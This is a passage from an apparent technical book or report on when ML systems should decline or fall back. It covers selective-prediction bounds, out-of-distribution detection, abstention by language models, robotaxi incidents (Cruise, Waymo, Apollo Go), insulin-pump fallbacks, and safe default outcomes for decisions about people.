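For a factory robot, declining means stopping. Suppose a needless stop costs €10 and the company values the harm of an injury at €1 million. The robot should then stop if the chance that somebody is within reach is above 1 in 100,000. A classifier confidence of 99.9% that an object is a crate is far too low to justify moving, and a test set of ordinary size is too small to verify a reported confidence of 99.999%. Model confidence alone is therefore a poor trigger for stopping where a single error can maim someone.

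Costs are often hard to state at all. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of putting a price on disengaging an autopilot. They work instead with two quantities that a provider can measure. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the model answers on input $x$ and 0 if it declines, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is $\phi = E[g(x)]$, the share of cases on which the model answers, and the selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

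$$R = \frac{E[\ell \, g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is reliable, also lowers risk. The risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered every case. At 96% coverage, it was wrong on 4.9% of the cases it answered, falling to 1.5% at 85% coverage and 0.9% at 79%.

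The shape of the curve depends on the score. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using the classifier's highest output probability as the score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. Another score, based on how much the output varied when the researchers switched off random parts of the network, gave an error rate above 20% at the same coverage. A score only has to rank the model's answers so that the wrong ones tend to come last, so it doesn't need to be an accurate probability.

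### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 1% errors on a test set may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, "selection with guaranteed risk", allows for luck. The provider chooses a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of missing it, and collects $m$ labelled cases that played no part in training the model. The algorithm then works as follows:

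1. Sort the cases by the model's confidence.
2. Place the threshold at the middle case, and count the errors $e$ among the $n$ cases at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate above the threshold.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining half of the range, for $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds, and output the last threshold with its bound.

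The bound in step 3 is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of seeing so few errors would be only $\delta/k$. The algorithm divides $\delta$ by $k$ because it tries $k$ thresholds, and each one could show few errors by luck. With 5,000 cases and $\delta = 0.001$, it tries 13 thresholds. Even if the model made no errors on 1,000 accepted cases, the bound $b$ would be 0.94%.

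On CIFAR-10 with a 1% target, the algorithm chose a threshold at which the model answered 79% of a separate set of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99%, at 99.9% confidence. That bound looks too low, because their figures imply about 31 errors among roughly 3,900 accepted cases, for which the formula gives about 1.5%. The method is sound, but a provider who needs a bound of 1% would have to accept fewer images than the published table suggests.

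The guarantee holds only if the new cases and the calibration data are all independent draws from the same distribution. A bank that sets its threshold in a boom has no guarantee in a recession, and a factory loses its guarantee when it installs a new camera. Retraining the model also means calibrating again, because the new version will rank cases differently. The algorithm does not detect when the assumption fails, which is a good reason to run an out-of-distribution detector alongside it.

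### Declining can widen the gap between groups

The bound is also an average over everybody who gets an answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that declining to answer can improve average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. The paper calls this failure insidious, because the system appears to work well unless somebody checks each group separately.

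It can happen when a model relies on a pattern that holds for most people but not for a particular group. Suppose a credit model treats a long history with one bank as a sign of reliability, and many recent immigrants are reliable borrowers without one. In this made-up example, each group has 1,000 applicants:

| | Long-term residents | Recent immigrants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model answers every case | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) |
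| Correct answers it declines to give | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Wrong answers it declines to give | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Errors among the answers it gives | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 150 of 650 (23.1%) | 160 of 1,550 (10.3%) |

The overall error rate falls, but recent immigrants are worse off. The model is wrong more often when it decides their cases, and it sends 35% of them to a slower manual process, compared with 10% of long-term residents.

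The main remedy is to make the model about equally accurate for all groups before allowing it to decline cases. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes how Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Selective prediction can work well on the resulting models, but they are hard to obtain because the method requires knowing who belongs to which group. Jones and colleagues regard training such models without much extra information as an open problem. Even if the model is equally accurate for all groups on the cases it decides, one group could still face more delays.

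A provider could also calculate the bound for each group separately. This would at least reveal the problem, but the guarantees would be weak for small groups. With 300 accepted cases and no errors, the bound is still about 3%. Setting a different threshold for each group might bring the error rates closer together, but in hiring and credit it could be unlawful discrimination.

### How detectors recognise an unfamiliar input

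An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, usually its highest output probability. Detectors that use this score treat low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it calculates internally just before it chooses a category. The features of training images in the same category tend to form a cluster, so the detector measures how far a new input's features lie from the nearest cluster. Density methods train a separate model to estimate how probable an input is, given the training data. A system can also run several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but models that make the same mistake will agree and trigger no warning.

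*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that all four approaches have a basic weakness. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs does not need to learn what an aeroplane looks like. If a picture of an aeroplane contains something that usually distinguishes dogs from cats, the classifier may label it "dog" with high confidence. It can also have low confidence in a familiar input, such as a blurred photograph that could show either animal.

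Feature distance fails if the network never learned the necessary features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that the distance score was barely better than chance. They also trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder cases. Selecting the most useful features raised detection scores by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds.

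Density seems closer to the right question, yet generative models sometimes assign a higher probability to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several classes of situations, no algorithm can reliably learn to detect inputs unlike its training data. Training data contain only familiar examples, while unfamiliar inputs could be almost anything, so a boundary that works well for one kind of unfamiliar input may fail for another. Fang also identifies conditions under which detection can be learned, and argues that they may hold in some practical settings. Detection is much more promising for a camera above a conveyor belt that carries six known parts than for a camera on a public road.

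### What the benchmarks show

Researchers usually report two measures, AUROC and an error rate at a fixed threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and Li and colleagues' dog detector scored 0.537. Researchers add the error rate because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a working system uses only one.

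*AOE* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, and most image benchmarks measure it this way. An engineer would naturally take it to mean the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two figures can be very different for the same detector, and a reader cannot tell from the abbreviation which one a supplier has used.

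OpenOOD is the standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which introduced its second major version, compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. The benchmark separates "near" inputs, which resemble the familiar categories, from "far" ones, which do not (Genç et al., *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, 2026). Near inputs are much harder to detect. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on a model that links images with text had an AUROC of 0.967 on far images (close-up pictures of textures) and missed 18% of them. On NINCO, a set of near images, its AUROC was 0.842 and it missed 61%. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that a larger multimodal model missed an average of only 4.3%, but in tests with far images.

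Li and colleagues' criticism applies only partly to detectors of this type, because their underlying models have learned about many more things than the classifier's own categories. The detectors still perform poorly on near images, which are probably more important in practice, since an industrial robot is much more likely to encounter a worker in a new kind of protective suit than a picture of tree bark.

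A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make a better detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy among the less accurate versions, but declined slightly beyond the standard version's accuracy of 76%. No method was best for every version. A provider that retrains its model to improve accuracy should therefore test the detector again, even if the detector's code has not changed.

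### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank's model handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 1% are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. Each day it raises 95 real alarms and 990 false ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are real. Reviewers who find nothing unusual in most flagged cases may soon stop looking carefully.

The reason is that familiar cases are 99 times as common, so a small error rate on them outweighs a high detection rate on the others. This table also shows what would happen if a detector achieved the same rates at the bank as the image detector from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* did in its tests:

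| Detector | Unfamiliar cases caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |
| Image detector, far inputs | 82 | 495 | 14% |
| Image detector, near inputs | 39 | 495 | 7% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be real, assuming the detector still caught 95 of the 100 unfamiliar cases. If unfamiliar cases were ten times rarer, the original detector would raise about 1,000 alarms a day, of which nine or ten would be real.

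A detector that is nearly useless for individual cases can still reveal a change in the whole stream. If cases are independent, chance alone makes the daily number of alarms vary by about 30 either way, so an increase of 100 would be a clear signal. A rise in unfamiliar cases from 1% to 2.2% of all cases, or about 120 extra cases, would be enough to cause it. The bank could then check whether its selective prediction threshold still holds. Counting alarms over a day does not help the robot, which has to decide about the image in front of it.

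### A perfect detector would still miss most errors

A system that detects every unfamiliar input may still miss some of its model's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, one that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, in 54 test scenarios. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

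The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends on how common those inputs are. At the bank, suppose the model is wrong in all 100 unfamiliar cases each day and in 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones. It makes 595 errors a day, and a perfect detector catches the 100 in unfamiliar cases but misses the other 495, or 83%.

Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by how many of the classifier's errors they catch, whether or not the input was unfamiliar. When they compared six monitors, the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images was a poor guide to the ranking for detecting errors. They also suggest setting up the monitor without the training images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the monitor does not treat them as examples of safe inputs. This takes almost no extra work, but the gain is small. In their test of one simple monitor, the share of errors caught rose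 from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Their argument is convincing for evaluation, but whether an input is familiar still matters, because nobody can count errors on inputs that have not turned up yet. A threshold that catches most errors today depends on the calibration data, and checking for unfamiliar inputs is one of the few ways to notice that those data are out of date.

### Do language models decline when they should?

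A language model can decline to answer by replying that it does not know or that the question lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably 20 models do this on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For example, if a user says that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, the model should point out that the answer depends on the dog's weight.

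Results were nearly perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows, but nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than comparable models without it. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully worded standing instruction helped, but the researchers do not think it fixes the underlying weakness.

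Those models are now old, and newer results are mixed. Models have improved rapidly on factual questions. The benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions and a scale from −100 to 100, with points deducted for wrong answers but not for refusals. In November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026.

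The same leaderboard gives a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. The rate should be read together with accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, never answers in part and has a hallucination rate of 4% gives 16 wrong answers and declines the other 384. Its coverage is then 62% and its selective risk 2.6%, both of which would be useful for a provider to know.

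Models do much worse when the problem lies in the instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision–language models as robot controllers on 6,069 image–instruction pairs. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT 5.4 family, size made little difference and more reasoning led to fewer refusals, much as in AbstentionBench. If a warehouse worker tells a robot to "move the box" when there are two boxes, the worker cannot count on the model to ask which one.

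Providers may also struggle to find enough rare cases to test, but they could use invented ones instead. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that models' responses to questions about concepts that do not exist are a reliable proxy for how they handle real but rare ones.

### Training models to decline

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models guess partly because most mainstream evaluations reward guessing, as an exam does when it gives no marks for a blank answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by changing the rewards. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback, such as "I don't know", earns a value $c$ in between. If the chance of success is $p$, attempting the task earns $p$ on average, so the model should attempt it only when $p > c$, which is Chow's rule with rewards in place of penalties.

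Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error, handled these rewards badly. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, one common method produced an agent that always went to the safe square when $c$ was 0.3 or more, and almost never did so when $c$ was 0.1. Once an agent nearly always falls back, it makes too few attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised

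$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, which keeps up the pressure to attempt the task.

On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a small language model trained in this way with $c = 0.8$ made errors on 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% when only success earned a reward, and solved 3.1 percentage points fewer. The reduction in errors is impressive, but these figures also imply that the model solved no more than about 18% of the problems, so roughly a third of its answers were wrong. A model that followed the rule exactly would answer only when its chance of success was above 80%. Training made this model far more cautious, but its decisions about when to answer were not accurate enough to serve as a guarantee.

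### Can stated confidence serve as the trigger?

Many providers use a language model through another company's interface and cannot see its internal probabilities. They can still ask it how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a request for a probability that the answer was right. They used the Brier score,

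$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst at 0.367, nearly always gave a figure close to 25% or above 80%. Newer models were not always better, so a provider cannot assume that a working trigger will still work after an upgrade.

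A good Brier score does not guarantee a good trigger either. A model that is right 90% of the time and always outputs 90% confidence would score 0.09, better than any model in the test. But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of the probabilities they assign to possible outputs indicates much better whether they are right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that three models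 had separate internal signals for how likely they were to be right and for the confidence they would state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made it considerably more accurate, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that this works poorly if the model starts out giving almost the same number every time, because training then has few alternatives to reward. It proposes first teaching the model to use a wider range of numbers.

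How well a model follows an instruction to decline below a certain confidence depends on the instruction's wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested 20 wordings on Gemma 3 27B. With the threshold at 100%, the model should almost always have declined, but it did so more than 80% of the time with only 13 of the 20 wordings.

A provider with no access to the model's internal signals can use the model's stated confidence as a score and run Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm on labelled cases from its own service. The algorithm uses the scores only to rank answers, so it works even if answers given at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. But if nine in ten answers have the same score, no threshold can separate them, and the provider must accept or decline them all. It could instead ask the model the same question several times and use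 the level of agreement as the score, although a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high score.

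## What should a machine do when stopping is dangerous?

When the model that guides a factory machine becomes unreliable, the machine can usually stop. A press that halts with its jaws open cannot crush anybody, and the owner loses only production. But cutting the power may not be enough. The flywheel of a mechanical press keeps turning, so a brake has to hold the ram. A robot arm needs brakes that close when the current fails, or it will sag under its own weight. If the arm has pinned a worker against a fence, those brakes keep the worker trapped, so somebody must be able to release the brakes by hand.

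Some machines keep people safe only while they are running. If a ventilator fails, a valve can open to let in room air, but this helps only patients who can still breathe unaided. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A car can stop on a motorway, but the driver behind may not react in time.

A machine that is dangerous to stop needs a fail-operational design, which keeps the essential function going after a failure. For example, some airliners can land automatically even if one channel fails close to the ground, because the others complete the landing. This takes more equipment than a fail-safe design, since it needs either a third channel to outvote a faulty one or channels that can detect their own faults. Channels that use machine learning must also differ from each other.

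A cheaper alternative is graduated fallback, in which the machine gives up its functions in steps. Many designs combine the two. An airliner that loses one of its two engines keeps flying but diverts to a suitable airport. Regulators limit how far from such an airport it may fly, often to 180 minutes of flying time on a single engine.

### The minimal risk condition

For automated vehicles, the usual safe state is the "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Koopman also notes that safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

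The drive to that condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. At Level 3, where a person must be ready to drive, the car first prompts that person to take over. A Chinese draft standard described in *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) would require the car to be able to change lanes and park where it does not obstruct traffic if nobody responds. According to EVMagz, the car would also switch on its hazard lights and give alerts until it reaches a safe state. A Level 4 car has no driver to prompt, so it must carry out the manoeuvre itself, though the draft allows remote assistance.

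What a car can do after a failure depends on what still works. With all its sensors, it can leave at the next exit. If it can't see behind, it cannot safely change lanes, but it can slow down in its own lane. If it has lost nearly everything, it can only brake. Simpler manoeuvres need less equipment but tend to leave the car in more dangerous places.

### Cruise's pull-over in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with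 severe injuries.

Carrier Management (2024) reports findings by the engineering consultancy Exponent that the car's software miscalculated the woman's location, the car's own position and which part of the car had hit her. The software classified the crash as a side impact. The car's bodywork hid much of the woman from the lidar. A side camera showed her legs, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped again because a front wheel spun against her body and the software registered a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

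Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so in Burton's terms the cause was an insufficiency. Pulling over is a sensible response to many breakdowns, but it requires an accurate picture of the surroundings, which the car no longer had after the collision. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged designers to make the cars move off quickly. He recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the system has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car. This seems right for most crashes, since a minute's delay usually does far less harm than another injury, but a car stopped on a railway crossing would need a different rule.

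China's recommended standard, Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), calls for an automated car to stop when it detects a collision, unless the manufacturer states otherwise. That instruction would not have been enough for the Cruise car, which did stop but had no condition to meet before moving again.

California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the collision software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

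### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Remaining stopped can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo added these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but from about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting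 for them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

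Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so 1,593 probably overstates the problem. The 96% figure may understate it, because a car that drives on after half an hour counts the same as one that drives on after two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others hindered firefighters at two incidents, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many more. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension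 did not immediately clear the streets.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waiting half a minute for confirmation is reasonable for one car at a quiet junction, but the power cut caused many cars to request confirmation at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

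Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as having a blackout. A company director explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars that receive this information don't need to send a request about each dark signal. The company also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritising problems.

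Removing the need for confirmation is better than only answering requests faster, because the cars then depend less on people who may be busy. But the message still has to reach the cars, which could be difficult if the mobile network is down.

### Why a fleet is different from a single car

Suppose each of 800 robotaxis spends a thousandth of its time stopped in a traffic lane because of some problem. If the problems are independent, an average of 0.8 cars are blocking a lane at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are doing so is about one in 70 million. But cars in a fleet share software, maps, a control centre and often a mobile network. One event can therefore send a hundred of them into the same fallback mode, and a safety analysis of a single car would not cover the consequences.

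This seems to have happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the city's roads. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure". Nobody was hurt, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a news column from 凤凰网科技, attributes the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers. It says this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made the cars stop where they were, some of them on ring roads. Baidu has not confirmed this account. The service returned to some outlying districts in August, but by early September Baidu had published neither the cause nor its remedies, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

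China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems on 30 July, to take effect in July 2027 (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). According to 凤凰网科技, the June draft required a car's on-board system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. This requirement is sound because a car that has lost its connection can't rely on remote help.

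Waymo had two more stoppages in San Francisco in 2026, one involving crowds and the other flooding, and better handling of dark signals does little about either problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Once an electric car's battery is empty, it cannot move out of the way even if somebody tells it to. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

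Fleets therefore need their own fallback plan. During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. An operator could limit how many cars wait in one area, keep them away from fire stations and hospitals, and start sending them home before the streets fill up. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city.

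### Choosing a fallback

A designer can catch many of these problems with a simple table that lists every mode, from normal operation to the last resort, with what the mode needs to work, how long the machine can stay in it and what ends it. For each likely failure, the designer checks that the next mode doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. Cruise's pull-over would not have passed this check, because it relied on knowing what was around the car right after a collision that the car had misread.

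Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes is an example from medicine. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the dose from a pump. Most of these algorithms are conventional controllers, but the table would look much the same for a learned one. The main fallback is a preset basal rate, the steady supply of insulin that the patient needs even when not eating.

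| Mode | What it needs | How long it can last | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic dosing | Sensor, algorithm, connection and pump | As long as readings are recent and plausible | Missing or implausible readings, or a lost connection |
| Preset basal rate | Pump and a rate that still suits the patient | Hours or longer, if the patient checks glucose and doses for meals | Reliable readings return, or glucose goes too high or low |
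| Insulin paused | Good evidence that glucose is low or falling | An hour or two | Glucose recovers, or the time limit expires |
| Injections | Insulin, a glucose meter and somebody able to use them | Days or longer, with long-acting insulin | A working pump |

Switching an insulin pump off for good is unsafe. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, which wears off within hours, and a patient left without any can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Continuing the last automatic dose is also risky, because the algorithm may have raised it for a meal.

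The preset rate doesn't depend on the sensor or the algorithm. OpenAPS, an open-source system, sends the pump temporary rates that typically last 30 minutes. If no new command arrives in that time, the pump returns to the preset rate by itself, so no other component has to detect the failure.

However, returning an insulin pump to its preset basal rate can't undo a mistake the system has already made. Suppose a faulty sensor reads too high and the algorithm gives two units of insulin the patient did not need. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, a patient at 8 mmol/L will fall to about 3, well below the usual threshold of 3.9 for low blood sugar. Returning to the basal rate then adds more insulin while glucose is still falling. The pump should therefore sound an alarm and prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test when it switches. If the test confirms that glucose is dropping, the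 pump may need to pause insulin before resuming the basal rate.

A faulty update could make thousands of pumps switch to their preset rates on the same night. Many of the patients might then call the same helpline, although the pumps would not get in each other's way as robotaxis would.

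## What is a safe state for a decision about a person?

If the system that reviews benefit claims fails, the office can keep paying each claimant last month's amount while it looks for the fault, much as an insulin pump can fall back on a preset rate. But a first-time claimant has no previous payment to continue, and a job applicant or a traveller at a border has nothing comparable. If the system switches off, these people have to wait, and during that time the claimant's rent may fall due or the employer may hire somebody else.

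Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state". For a system that decides about people, the provider and deployer must choose in advance what happens to each open case when nobody trusts the model. They have roughly six options.

| Default outcome | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present situation | A benefit due for renewal continues | New applicants have nothing to keep |
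| Grant provisionally | A student enrols while the university checks a certificate | Somebody may have to withdraw the place later |
| Refuse | A bank declines a card payment | People who are entitled lose out at once |
| Postpone | A licence application waits | The applicant may miss a deadline |
| Pass to a person | An officer examines a passport by hand | The case waits until somebody is free |
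| Apply a simple published rule | A bank approves small loans below a fixed share of income | The rule ignores unusual circumstances |

If the default is to pass a case to a person, the office still has to decide what happens during the wait. For example, it could continue a benefit until an officer has looked at the file, or issue a temporary licence that expires after a month.

### Comparing the harm of each default

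Chow's rule gives the point at which a model should decline a case, and a similar calculation can help choose what happens to the person next. Let $q$ be the share of waiting cases in which the correct answer is no. Let $c_y$ be the cost of a wrong yes, and $c_n$ the cost of refusing an entitled person or making them wait. A default of yes costs $q\,c_y$ per case on average, and a default of no costs $(1-q)\,c_n$. Yes does less harm if

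$$q < \frac{c_n}{c_y + c_n}.$$

Here are two invented examples, the renewal of a benefit and a licence to transport dangerous goods such as petrol:

| | Benefit renewal | Dangerous-goods licence |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are not entitled or not fit | 5% | 2% |
| Cost of a wrongful payment or grant | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful stoppage or a delay | 20 | 5 |
| Average cost of continuing or granting | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
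| Average cost of stopping or delaying | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 |
| Less harmful default | Continue | Delay |

For the benefit, stopping every payment does 380 times as much harm as continuing them all. The office could misjudge the relative harm of the two errors by a factor of a hundred and still choose the right default. For the licence, the safe default is to make the applicant wait, because one unfit driver can cause a disaster, while a qualified driver who has to wait loses some pay. This result is much less secure, because if one month's delay does 5 units of harm, waiting does more harm than granting the licence once the delay exceeds about four months.

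$q$ should describe the people actually waiting. Perhaps only 0.2% of drivers renewing a licence after years without an accident are unfit. The expected harm is then 2 units per case from granting and 4.99 from delaying, so a temporary extension is the better default for these drivers even if new applicants should wait. A default can also change $q$. If people learn that the office grants every licence during an outage, unfit drivers may wait for the next one to apply.

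An office should count any harm that remains after it corrects a mistake. Paying a stopped benefit three weeks late does not help a tenant who has already lost their home. A sudden demand to return a wrongful payment can do more harm than the overpayment did, since the claimant may already have spent the money. An office that continues payments during a fault could promise not to reclaim them from people who reported their circumstances honestly. In the example, writing off every wrongful payment would cost only 0.05 units per case.

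It also matters who is harmed by a wrong decision. Taxpayers share the cost of a wrongful payment, while a wrongful stoppage falls on one household that probably has few savings. If the dangerous-goods licence is wrongly granted, the people most at risk include other road users, who have no say in the decision.

### What the calculation leaves out

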